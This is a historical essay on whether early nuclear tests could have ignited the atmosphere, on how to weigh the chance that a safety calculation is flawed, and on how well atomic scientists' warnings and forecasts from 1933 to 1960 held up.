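They also calculated that the ocean would need about 20 times as much deuterium as it has before it could be set off, or one deuterium atom for every 300 hydrogen atoms instead of one for every 6,000. Even then, it would take about 20 million megatons, or 400,000 times the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded.

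Livermore designs nuclear weapons, so it had an interest in a reassuring answer. But its scientists exaggerated the inputs that favoured ignition, often by large factors, and their calculations still came nowhere near it. Together with the measurements, this establishes that although nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, the reaction cannot spread through the air.

### How sure the physicists were in 1945

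Bethe later said he had been completely certain that ignition would not happen. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he said in a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus, and in Oppenheimer's place he would not have bothered to visit Compton in Michigan. Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was sick of the subject after the exchange with Dudley and played down the worries of 1945. There is some support for this suspicion, since Conant was afraid when he saw the Trinity flash, and Teller said in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity. But Conant's fear lasted only a moment, and Teller had a motive to exaggerate, so neither shows that a physicist who knew the calculations expected trouble.

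We can't infer the odds from Fermi's joking bets either. Time magazine described an "uncollectible bet" in which a distinguished scientist offered ten to one that the bomb would set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Anyone betting against ignition could safely have accepted any odds, because if they lost, nobody would have survived to collect.

The physicists' record on a related question is more useful. Bethe told Horgan that in 1942 the group thought it might be very easy to ignite liquid deuterium with an atomic bomb, but later found it very difficult. Deuterium is a much better fuel than air, and they misjudged it in the same year that Bethe dismissed the danger to the atmosphere. They had overestimated how easily fusion would start, which makes their conclusion about nitrogen look safer, but the mistake also shows that they were working at the edge of what they understood.

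Bridgman, the high-pressure physicist, made this kind of objection to Bethe in early 1946, before the Navy's bomb tests in the Pacific. He thought that even the best minds lacked the imagination to foresee what might happen in conditions so far beyond experience. To an outsider, he wrote, the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak. He worried most that if people learned scientists had relied on a flimsy safety argument, they might turn against science and suppress its freedom.

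Los Alamos forwarded the letter to General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, on 13 March 1946. Bethe's article for the public came out two days later, and LA-602 followed in August. Given the timing, Bridgman may have prompted the full report, but no known document confirms it.

### Who was told

Very few people outside the project seem to have known about the question before Trinity. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner and the author of *The Doomsday Machine*, found no evidence that the scientists raised it with American civilian authorities. They apparently decided among themselves that the risk was acceptable. If Buck reported Compton correctly, Compton was prepared to accept a three-in-a-million chance of ignition on behalf of everyone alive. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so the expected loss was about 7,000 lives.

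Hitler did hear a version of the fear. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission reaction might continue without limit, and getting no final answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the idea of ruling over a glowing star. Speer's question was about fission, not nitrogen fusing in the air. The fear was not why Germany failed to build a bomb. The German scientists doubted that they could finish one in time to affect the war.

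The American public got only part of the argument after the war. Bethe's article explained why existing bombs were safe, but LA-602, with its "disquieting" factor of 1.6, stayed secret until February 1973. Secrecy would have been hard to avoid in wartime, but for a calculation about the air it was more difficult to defend afterwards, and it kept most of the world's physicists from looking for mistakes.

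### The chance that the argument was wrong

Bethe and Dudley disagreed about whether the calculated risk was zero or three in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why that difference may hardly matter. A calculation gives the chance of a catastrophe on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. Let *r* be the calculated risk, *q* the chance that the argument is flawed and *s* the risk if it is. Then

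$$\text{total risk} = (1-q)\,r + q\,s$$

The second term is the part that the calculation leaves out. Suppose the calculated risk is three in a million, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 1% if it were. The total is

$$0.999 \times 0.000003 + 0.001 \times 0.01 \approx 0.000013$$

That is 13 in a million, and 10 of the 13 come from the possibility of a flaw. If Bethe was right that the calculated risk was zero, the total only falls to 10 in a million. The answer is much more sensitive to the other two numbers:

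| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk, with a calculated risk of 3 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 3 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 4 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 13 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 103 in a million |

Serious flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all received the scrutiny that top journals get. They also cite hospital studies that imply mistakes in about 1–2% of drug doses, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. Physicists checking a bomb are probably more careful, but it is hard to believe they are thousands of times more careful.

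Long arguments are especially vulnerable to error. An influential safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York used about 30 steps to calculate that the risk of destroying the Earth was below two in a billion per year. If each step had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is more than a million times the calculated risk.

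The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the analysis ignored the observer selection effect. Ord and colleagues present this as a flaw that physicists found and fixed. If Kent is right that the fix also contains a basic error, the example supports their argument more strongly than they intended.

When a calculated risk is close to zero, doubt about the argument behind it can raise the estimate much more than lower it. A moderate estimate could move either way. A more serious difficulty is that the formula depends on the risk if the argument is flawed, which nobody knows how to measure. Most mistakes in a safety argument leave its conclusion true. The 1% in the example is only an illustration, and a critic who used one in a million instead would find almost no extra risk.

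### What Castle Bravo shows

Ord and colleagues cite another nuclear test as their example of a failed model in the hard sciences. On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Castle Bravo test. The designers had predicted 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb released 15. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

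The usual explanation is that the designers misjudged the lithium in the fuel. Neutrons can turn lithium into tritium, which fuses readily with deuterium. The designers knew that the lighter isotope, lithium-6, would react this way, but supposedly treated the more common lithium-7 as inert. Ord and colleagues repeat this account and add that lithium-7 contributed most of the explosion's energy.

That explanation is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that lithium-7 played only a minor part in Bravo's yield, according to modern computer codes at Los Alamos. A colleague at Livermore got similar results with that laboratory's own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect the original calculation had other faults, perhaps in how it described materials under extreme pressure and heat, but think the real reason may never be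 known. They don't include the calculations, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion, but the agreement between two laboratories still makes it more credible than the older explanation.

The designers really were ignorant about lithium-7, which helps explain why the story caught on. A paper published on the day of the test estimated the cross section of one reaction that makes tritium from lithium-7 at 50 thousandths of a barn. By July, Los Alamos had raised its estimate to 325 thousandths, close to the modern value.

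Without the lithium explanation, Bravo is arguably a better warning about hidden flaws. Skilled physicists with a great deal at stake were wrong by a factor of about two, and 70 years later their successors still can't say for certain why. But predicting a yield takes much more precision than showing that air will not burn. The yield depends on details of the bomb, and a factor of two counts as a bad miss. To rule out ignition, physicists only had to show that the bomb fell short of what ignition required, and most of the shortfalls were enormous.

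### Several margins instead of one

An error as large as Bravo's would have eliminated the safety factor of 1.6, but the Trinity bomb was also far too weak to heat enough air to the temperature at which the factor was that low. The atmosphere could have ignited only if the physicists had been wrong about both how readily hot air burns and how much of it the bomb could heat.

Ord and colleagues recommend arguments of this kind because a second, independent argument can hold when the first fails. Their example is a 2008 analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. According to the analysis, any black holes would evaporate, and even if they did not, they probably could not lose their electric charge and become the neutral kind that could be dangerous. If both arguments failed, cosmic rays would be making the same objects, and any that could quickly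 consume the Earth would already have destroyed the dense stars that astronomers still observe.

How much a second argument reduces the risk depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose two arguments each rule out ignition, each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk of ignition if both are flawed is still 1%. If the flaws are completely independent, the total risk is one in 100 million. If a flaw in the first argument means a 10% chance of a flaw in the second, the total risk is one in a million.

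The ignition arguments were partly independent. The estimate of how much air the bomb could heat hardly depends on the nitrogen cross-section, and the comparison with stars checks the result against nature. But the same few people produced most of the work, and they could all have overlooked the same process. Wiescher and Langanke note that LA-602 left out the reaction in which neutrons from the bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. Nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere by the 1960s. The reaction could never have spread through the air, because it uses up a neutron without producing another.

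A physicist who had seen the calculations could reasonably have put the risk of igniting the atmosphere at Trinity below one in a million. That figure is a judgment about how likely several large errors were to occur together, and it can't be calculated from a formula. Bethe was right about the physics when he called ignition "simply impossible", but he didn't allow for a mistake that he and his colleagues might have shared. Compton had not seen the calculations, so he had good reason to be less sure.

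The safety margin was smaller for hydrogen bombs. Bravo released about a third of the energy needed to heat the nuclei in the 7-metre sphere, so safety depended mainly on the air's low temperature and rapid loss of energy. Teller was therefore sensible to have Breit check the calculation before the first hydrogen bomb test, even though the answer did not change.

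## Atomic physicists' warnings before Hiroshima, 1933–45

Physicists could calculate whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Their other warnings about the bomb were harder to check because they depended on what governments would do. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who left Germany when Hitler took power in 1933, initiated most of these warnings.

### The chain reaction and the secret patent

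In September 1933, The Times reported a speech in which Ernest Rutherford, Britain's most eminent nuclear physicist, said that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". As Hargittai recounts in *Leo Szilard*, Szilard was thinking about this report at a London traffic light when he saw how Rutherford might be wrong. If an element absorbed one neutron and gave off two, those two could strike other nuclei and release four.

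If each reaction causes *k* more on average, a single reaction leads to *k*<sup>*n*</sup> reactions after *n* steps. When *k* is below 1, the process dies out. When *k* is 2, the total after 80 doublings is about 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, roughly the number of nuclei in a kilogram of uranium.

Szilard did not know of any element that behaved this way. Nobody yet knew about fission, and in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein told Grace that Szilard was imagining something more like artificial radioactivity, in which a neutron makes a stable atom radioactive. Some of the reactions he proposed would have released no energy at all. Wellerstein sees no good reason for anyone in 1934 to have thought the idea would work, and calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary". Rutherford was right about every method then known, since firing particles at atoms used more energy than it released.

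Szilard patented the chain reaction in 1934 and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty, which kept it secret. He told the government that the reaction might lead to explosives "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". Historians disagree about his purpose. In *Leo Szilard*, Bernstein (1987) writes that Szilard wanted to keep the idea from Hitler's scientists, while Wellerstein thinks he wanted the British military to fund research. MIRI's *New report*, which summarises a 2015 study of Szilard by Katja Grace, concludes that the patent achieved neither aim.

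On 21 December 1938, Szilard asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. That same month, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that neutrons could split uranium. Szilard heard the news in January and cabled London to reinstate the patent.

Grace credits Szilard with predicting correctly that a chain reaction was possible and could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. But in 1934 he had no evidence for the mechanism, so his prediction was closer to an inspired guess than a justified forecast. His years of thinking about it also gave him only a short lead. According to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each independently thought of a chain reaction, all within about a week, once they knew about fission.

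### Fermi's 10 per cent

Fermi had just arrived at Columbia University, where Szilard was trying to start experiments. Szilard asked a mutual colleague, Isidor Rabi, to tell Fermi that the possibility of a chain reaction should stay secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!" In his reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard describes going with Rabi to ask why. Fermi said there was only a remote possibility that fission would release neutrons and allow a chain reaction. When Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said 10 per cent, and Rabi answered that 10 per cent was not remote if they might die of it.

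Szilard told this story on tape many years later, so the exact figure may not be reliable. If accurate, it is one of the few probabilities anyone attached to these early warnings. Fission does release neutrons, so Fermi's forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.81, but one outcome isn't enough to conclude that he was badly calibrated.

Szilard didn't put a number on the chance of a chain reaction. Even in October 1939, in a memorandum titled *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*, he told the government only that a chain reaction in uranium and graphite was "quite possible" and that nobody could confidently predict success. He and Fermi may not have been far apart on the odds. Both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. If the chance was 10%,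 Szilard had the better argument, because the first precaution he wanted was only a delay in publishing some papers.

In the spring of 1939, Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had done the most to explain fission, also strongly doubted that it could cause a devastating explosion. Joliot and his colleagues in Paris expected nuclear power stations to come long before bombs, if bombs ever came.

These doubts had a good technical basis. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that fissions readily, and physicists at the time pictured a bomb as many tons of the natural metal. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), points out that the doubters were entirely right about such a bomb. But they hadn't seriously considered separating out the uranium-235, and nobody had yet thought of using plutonium, which forms in reactors. They made much the same mistake as the mechanics who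 failed to notice that a diagram of car faults had whole branches missing.

In the spring of 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that industry could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb. Szilard had missed this possibility. He had also missed plutonium, which he learned about in May 1940 from Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton.

### The campaign to stop publication

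A chain reaction needs more than one neutron from each fission, because some neutrons escape and other nuclei absorb some. On 3 March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn bombarded uranium at Columbia and saw that it gave off neutrons. The Columbia physicists estimated about two per fission, which would make a chain reaction only barely possible. The true average is about 2.5.

Szilard wanted to keep this number from Germany. He proposed that physicists in America, Britain, France and Denmark keep sending their papers to journals, to establish who made each discovery first, but ask the editors not to print them. The physicists would share the results privately. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to follow the majority. Bohr thought the secret would get out anyway but drafted a letter asking his institute to cooperate. Two leading British physicists promised their support.

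The French refused. Joliot's team had already announced in March that fission releases neutrons, and on 7 April Joliot cabled that he would publish the rest. Weart lists several reasons. Joliot believed in open science and feared that competitors would get the credit and the research money if the agreement broke down. A garbled news release had convinced his team that an American laboratory had already published the result. They also thought the plan came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia, and would have found it more plausible coming from Fermi or Bohr.

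Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission on 22 April. The estimate quickly prompted the physicist George Thomson to alert the British government. In Germany, it led Georg Joos to write to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth to tell the War Office that the first country to use nuclear explosives would have an unbeatable advantage. On 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the War Office started a secret project immediately afterwards.

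Szilard had therefore been right that publication would alert Germany. Silence would have been less likely to keep Germany from the idea for long, because several physicists had easily thought of a chain reaction on their own. A delay of some months seems a fair guess.

Szilard's second attempt to keep fission research secret went better. In February 1940 he withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor from uranium and graphite, a form of carbon, and he persuaded Turner to hold back the paper that predicted plutonium. After Fermi measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs, Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret. Fermi lost his temper, but the head of the department took Szilard's side. That summer, as France fell, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them, an arrangement in which the government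 had no part.

German physicists made the same measurement of carbon and got more than twice Fermi's figure, probably because their graphite contained impurities. They decided that graphite would not work in a reactor and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks the course of the war might conceivably have changed if Fermi had published his figure.

MIRI's summary of Grace's study more cautiously concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have made much difference because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. This is more convincing, since building a bomb takes much more than a working reactor. The Americans had a reactor running in December 1942 and still needed two and a half years and an enormous new industry to reach the Trinity test.

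### Einstein's letter

In July 1939 Szilard calculated that uranium and graphite together would probably sustain a chain reaction. He worried that Germany might buy uranium from the Belgian Congo, and he remembered that Albert Einstein knew the Queen of the Belgians. He and the physicist Eugene Wigner drove to Long Island to see Einstein, who had not heard that a chain reaction was possible but understood the idea at once. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew President Roosevelt, then advised Szilard to take the matter to the White House instead. Szilard drafted a letter to Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, and Einstein signed it.

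In the letter, Einstein called powerful bombs conceivable but much less certain than a chain reaction. He thought a bomb carried by boat might destroy a port, but that it might be too heavy to carry by air. He was wrong about the weight because he too was imagining a bomb of natural uranium.

His limited evidence suggested that Germany was interested in uranium, but not that it was ahead. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over, and the son of a senior German official was attached to a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American experiments.

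Sachs delivered the letter in October, and Roosevelt appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards. At its first meeting, an army officer told the physicists that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good. The committee promised $6,000 for graphite and experiments, and the money arrived the following spring. Szilard recalled that nobody in the United States did any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium in the meantime.

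Popular histories often treat the letter as the start of the Manhattan Project, and Hargittai writes that it eventually led to the project. Wellerstein thinks the bomb would have arrived at about the same time without it. By 1941 the Americans thought reactors were probably feasible but bombs too difficult to justify the effort. That changed because a British committee concluded that the United States could build a bomb fairly easily. Ord writes that Briggs filed away the report the British sent without showing it to his scientists, and that Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, then flew out to ask what had happened.

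Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, then took control of the work and sped it up. The United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three. According to Grace's study, Roosevelt's committee doesn't appear to have caused the acceleration.

### The race with Germany

The physicists who feared a German bomb had good reasons in 1939. Germans had discovered fission, and the country had excellent physicists, a strong chemical industry and a government preparing for war. Germany's secret project began almost six months before Briggs's committee first met. Germany was probably ahead for a short time, although Szilard and Einstein couldn't have known this.

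The lead did not last. Besides making the mistake about graphite, the German physicists seem never to have considered a bomb that used fast neutrons. In a bomb that relied on slow neutrons, the heat would push the uranium apart before much of it had reacted. The Americans also overlooked this for two years, until the British told them.

In June 1942 Speer and the physicists advising him concluded that a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany was also short of materials and workers. It gave up on a wartime bomb only months before the United States committed to building one.

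*Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the physicists' advocacy as a tragic error. It argues that the advocacy mainly brought nuclear weapons forward, plausibly by a decade, because the United States would have found it hard to justify spending 0.4% of its GDP on a bomb in peacetime. It suggests that countries might have had a better chance of agreeing on controls if nobody had built a bomb until after Stalin died in 1953.

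Wellerstein's account of the letter seems to weaken this argument, but fear of Germany also drove the work in Britain. Frisch and Peierls warned the British government in 1940 that Germany might already be developing the weapon. That fear probably sped up the bomb, even if Einstein's letter did not. The figure of a decade is much more speculative, because the essay assumes that no other government would have made a comparable effort in the late 1940s, when the science was public and both superpowers were arming against each other.

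It is also hard to blame the physicists for starting work on the bomb. Nobody in 1940 could rule out Hitler getting it first, and the result could have been catastrophic. Rabi's reply to Fermi applies here too. The case against them is stronger for the later years, when better evidence was available but few people acted on it. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

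Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left the project at the end of that year. In a 1985 essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he wrote that he had joined because he believed only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using a bomb. Once he learned that the Germans had abandoned theirs, he had no reason to stay. He is usually described as the only scientist who left for reasons of conscience. When he asked colleagues why they were staying, most told him they wanted to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan.

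### The Franck Report

Germany surrendered in May 1945. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton told his laboratory in Chicago about this conclusion, and the physicist James Franck formed a committee of seven, including Szilard, to write a reply. They finished on 11 June, five weeks before the Trinity test.

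Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, argued that a surprise attack would be a mistake whether or not countries could agree to control the bomb. If an agreement was possible, the United States would need other countries' trust and should demonstrate the bomb to their representatives in a desert or on a barren island. If an agreement was unlikely, even a demonstration might be unwise, because it would start an arms race before the United States had built up a large stockpile. They wrote that they had helped create the weapon out of fear of Germany and had lived in "constant apprehension" to the last day of the war in Europe, so the evidence that persuaded Rotblat had evidently not reached or convinced them.

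Their report contains several predictions that historians can check:

| Prediction in June 1945 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Secrecy can protect the United States for only a few years, because other countries know the basic science | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with much help from spies |
| The United States cannot monopolise uranium | It and Britain controlled about 90% of high-grade ore in 1945, but lower grades were plentiful |
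| Other countries will need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and eight to ten to draw even | The first Soviet bomb took four years, but the Soviet stockpile took about 30 to match the American one |
| In ten years, a bomb may equal 20,000 tons of TNT | Trinity did so five weeks later, and a hydrogen bomb released 750 times as much in 1954 |
| The first bombs may not break Japan's will to resist | Japan announced its surrender nine days after Hiroshima, but the Soviet Union had also declared war, and historians dispute which mattered more |
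| A surprise attack will destroy trust and may ruin the chance of international control | Negotiations on control failed, for disputed reasons |

Franck and colleagues were most accurate about how long the secret would last, which depended mostly on physics and engineering. Their estimate was well grounded because they knew what Soviet physicists had understood in 1940. They greatly underestimated how powerful the weapons would become.

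The prediction about trust can't be tested, because nobody tried a demonstration. *Are you really in a race?* attributes the failure of international control both to a lack of American interest and to Stalin's distrust. Stalin already knew about the bomb from his spies and had reason to distrust an ally that had kept it from him, so a demonstration might not have changed much.

Szilard himself had argued the opposite a year and a half earlier. In January 1944 he wrote to Bush that political action to control uranium would hardly be possible unless atomic bombs had "actually been used in this war". His knowledge of physics had not changed much in between, and he could not use it to predict how governments would react. Franck and colleagues admitted that they did not speak with authority on international policy.

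Wellerstein notes that Bohr and Bush also feared an arms race, and that Bush, a senior government official, pressed Secretary of War Henry Stimson to start planning for international control before the war ended.

### The Chicago poll and Szilard's petition

A panel of four senior physicists, Compton, Fermi, Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, rejected the plan for a demonstration, reporting in mid-June that they could think of none likely to end the war. Ptak (2008) quotes their conclusion: "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use."

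In July Compton asked the chemist Farrington Daniels to find out what the Chicago scientists thought. About 150 of the 250 replied. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, dated the vote Thursday 18 July, but the 18th was a Wednesday, and the vote probably took place on the 12th, before Trinity. The scientists chose among five ways of using the new weapons:

| Option | Votes | Share |
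|---|---|---|
| Use them in whatever way is militarily most effective in making Japan surrender quickly at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the weapons publicly but do not use them in the war | 16 | 11% |
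| Keep them as secret as possible and do not use them in the war | 3 | 2% |

Either side could cite this result. About 83% wanted some kind of demonstration before or instead of full use, but 87% chose an option that allowed full use in the end. The most popular answer was also ambiguous, since a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean anything from an explosion over empty land to an attack on a naval base.

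Szilard was meanwhile collecting signatures for a petition to President Truman. His first draft, dated 3 July, called atomic bombs "a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and asked Truman not to use them in that phase of the war, as *On July 4, 1945* recounts. He softened it to win more support. In the final version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard and 69 colleagues said that atomic attacks on Japan could not be justified at least until the United States had published detailed surrender terms and given Japan the chance to accept them.

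In the petition, Szilard and his co-signers also forecast that if rival powers were left in uncontrolled possession of these weapons, the cities of every nation would be in "continuous danger of sudden annihilation". They gave no probability or date. Within about 15 years, both superpowers had long-range missiles, and the forecast correctly described what nuclear-armed states could do to each other.

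The warning had no effect on the decision to use the bomb. Szilard's petition did not reach Truman or Stimson before the bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August. General Groves had long distrusted Szilard and had once wanted to imprison him as a security risk, but Stimson stopped him.

Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis on why Szilard and his colleagues had little influence. Langosco is not fully convinced by the report's stronger claim, that the only reliable way to affect such decisions is to be the person making them. Heаccepts the weaker claim that scientists who want influence need to understand the institutions they work in. Szilard's record supports this weaker claim. He failed to persuade Joliot partly because the French saw him as a marginal figure, and his request for restraint in 1945 had to pass through an army that was about to use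 the weapon.

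## What the atomic scientists predicted after Hiroshima

During the war, the physicists had argued about the bomb in secret memoranda that few people outside the project read, but after August 1945 they could argue in public. A London science editor, quoted in Time's *Heads Up*, wrote that Hiroshima had "shocked the scientists into revolt". Over the next few years the scientists made many predictions, some with dates or numbers that historians can check.

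### The scientists' movement

In autumn 1945, scientists from the Manhattan Project's laboratories formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists. Its first chairman, William Higinbotham, soon wanted to admit scientists who had not worked on the bomb, because he expected the group to weaken once its members returned to their universities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None* (2007), some members feared that this would dilute their special standing, but within months the group had merged into the wider Federation of American Scientists. In Chicago that December, Eugene Rabinowitch, a co-author of the Franck Report, helped found the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

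The federation's first book, *One World or None* (Compton, Bohr and colleagues, 1946), cost a dollar and sold 100,000 copies. Its contributors included Einstein, Oppenheimer, Bethe, Szilard and General H. H. Arnold, who had commanded the American air forces in the war.

The movement won its first fight, over who would control atomic energy in the United States. The War Department backed a bill that would have left the army with considerable influence. The scientists lobbied against it and supported a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon. Truman signed a version of McMahon's bill in August 1946, and a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the bomb programme the following January. The law still imposed very strict secrecy.

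International control failed. The Nation's *Atom Bomb* reported that Truman had promised in August 1945 that the three nations holding the secret would keep it until "means have been found to control the bomb". In March 1946 a committee that relied heavily on Oppenheimer's ideas proposed an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June, adding that no great power should be able to veto punishment of a country that broke the rules.

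Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks first. Soviet physicists started their first reactor on 25 December 1946. Five days later, a United Nations commission endorsed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement.

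In a study whose abstract is reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons*, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe found that even radical plans for control can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival, but that the support may be "tenuous and cynical". That seems to describe both governments fairly in 1946. The Baruch Plan's failure makes the scientists' forecasts easier to judge, because they had predicted what would happen without international control, which was never established.

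### The secret could not be kept

In December 1946 Einstein summed up the scientists' position for another of their groups, the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists: "There is no secret, and there is no defense" (quoted in Glaser 2025, *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies*).

Irving Langmuir, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who had visited the Soviet Union in 1945, thought the Russians might have a bomb in three years. According to Time's *World War III Preview*, he scoffed at General Groves, who had told a Senate committee that the Russians would need 20 to 60 years. In the same book, Bethe and the physicist Frederick Seitz estimated that almost any industrial nation could build a bomb in about five years and, as Time reported, thought it would not need to steal any secrets.

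| Forecast | Implied date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| An American scientist quoted in Time in 1945: "two to five years" | 1947–50 |
| Langmuir, early 1946: perhaps three years | 1949 |
| Seitz and Bethe, early 1946: about five years | 1951 |
| Groves, 1945: 20 to 60 years | 1965–2005 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Langmuir's estimate was almost exactly right, Seitz and Bethe's was about a year and a half too long, and even Groves's lowest was 16 years too long.

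Ord reports a common estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme one to two years, which would put a Soviet bomb without espionage in 1950 or 1951. Those dates are still within the scientists' range, and they make Seitz and Bethe's prediction look even more accurate. Groves had counted partly on American and British purchases of uranium ore. But Soviet troops found uranium in Germany, and the head of the Soviet programme thought this had brought his first plutonium reactor forward by about a year.

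Both sides had a motive for their estimates. A long monopoly would have justified Groves's secrecy, and a short one would have strengthened the scientists' case for international control. The scientists also had better evidence than Groves, because they knew how little of the work depended on secrets and how good the Soviet physicists were.

Most other countries took longer than five years. Although Britain had taken part in the Manhattan Project, it did not test a bomb until 1952. France followed in 1960 and China in 1964.

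### There was no defence

The physicist Louis Ridenour wrote the chapter of *One World or None* called "There is no defence". In the Second World War, defenders could wear down a bombing campaign by shooting down one aircraft in ten on every raid, because the bombers had to keep coming back. An atomic bomber has to get through only once. Suppose an enemy sends 50 atomic bombs and the defenders have a 90% chance of stopping each one. On average five will get through, and the chance of stopping all 50 is

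$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$$

or about one in 200. The Federation of American Scientists credits Ridenour with foreseeing cruise missiles and the immense difficulty of stopping missiles. No country has yet built a defence that could stop a large nuclear attack, so this forecast has held up completely.

Other authors' predictions about society have proved less accurate. The physicist Edward Condon warned that saboteurs could hide a bomb "under the counter of a candy store", and that guarding against them would require a stricter police state than any in history. Harold Urey, a chemist who had worked on separating uranium isotopes, expected Americans to lose their liberties under a rigid military dictatorship long before any bombs fell.

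In its 2007 review, the federation called Condon's discussion "frighteningly relevant" and said Urey was "right on target" about fear and secrecy. These judgments are generous, and the federation was reviewing its own book. Nobody has set off a hidden nuclear bomb. The early Cold War brought loyalty investigations and extensive secrecy to the United States, but the country did not become a military dictatorship.

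### Many countries would arm

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. Dozens of other countries have had the money and engineers to build a bomb since 1946 but have not.

Seitz and Bethe were therefore broadly right about what industrial countries could do, but wrong to expect that most countries able to build a bomb would want one. According to the federation's review, the scientists imagined a world of several wary nuclear powers in shifting alliances, like Europe before 1914. They did not foresee the Cold War's division into two blocs. That division probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, because countries under American or Soviet protection had less need of their own. Most countries later promised not to acquire them by joining the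 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970.

### Without world control, there would be war

According to Time, the scientists of 1946 saw only one solution, a world government strong enough to make war impossible, and they warned that there was "not much time". In a March 1946 article on whether a bomb could ignite the air, Bethe called atomic war an "immeasurably greater danger" than the chance that the physicists had made a mistake. He was surely right, given how small that chance was. Like these, most of the warnings from these years included no probability or date that could be checked against what happened.

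C. P. Snow was a British novelist who had trained in chemistry and physics and spent 20 years as a government official, part of it managing scientific staff. He had never worked on nuclear weapons, but he claimed to be telling the public what all physical scientists knew. In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science* (1960), he predicted that without an agreement to stop nuclear tests, the arms race would speed up and China and "several other states" would have a stock of bombs within six years. He continued, "Within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off."

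Snow called his prediction a certainty, and it covered bombs that went off by accident as well as in war. The economist Thomas Schelling later quoted him as calling nuclear war within the decade a "mathematical certainty" (Schelling (2005), in *An Astonishing Sixty Years*), but that phrase does not appear in the published speech.

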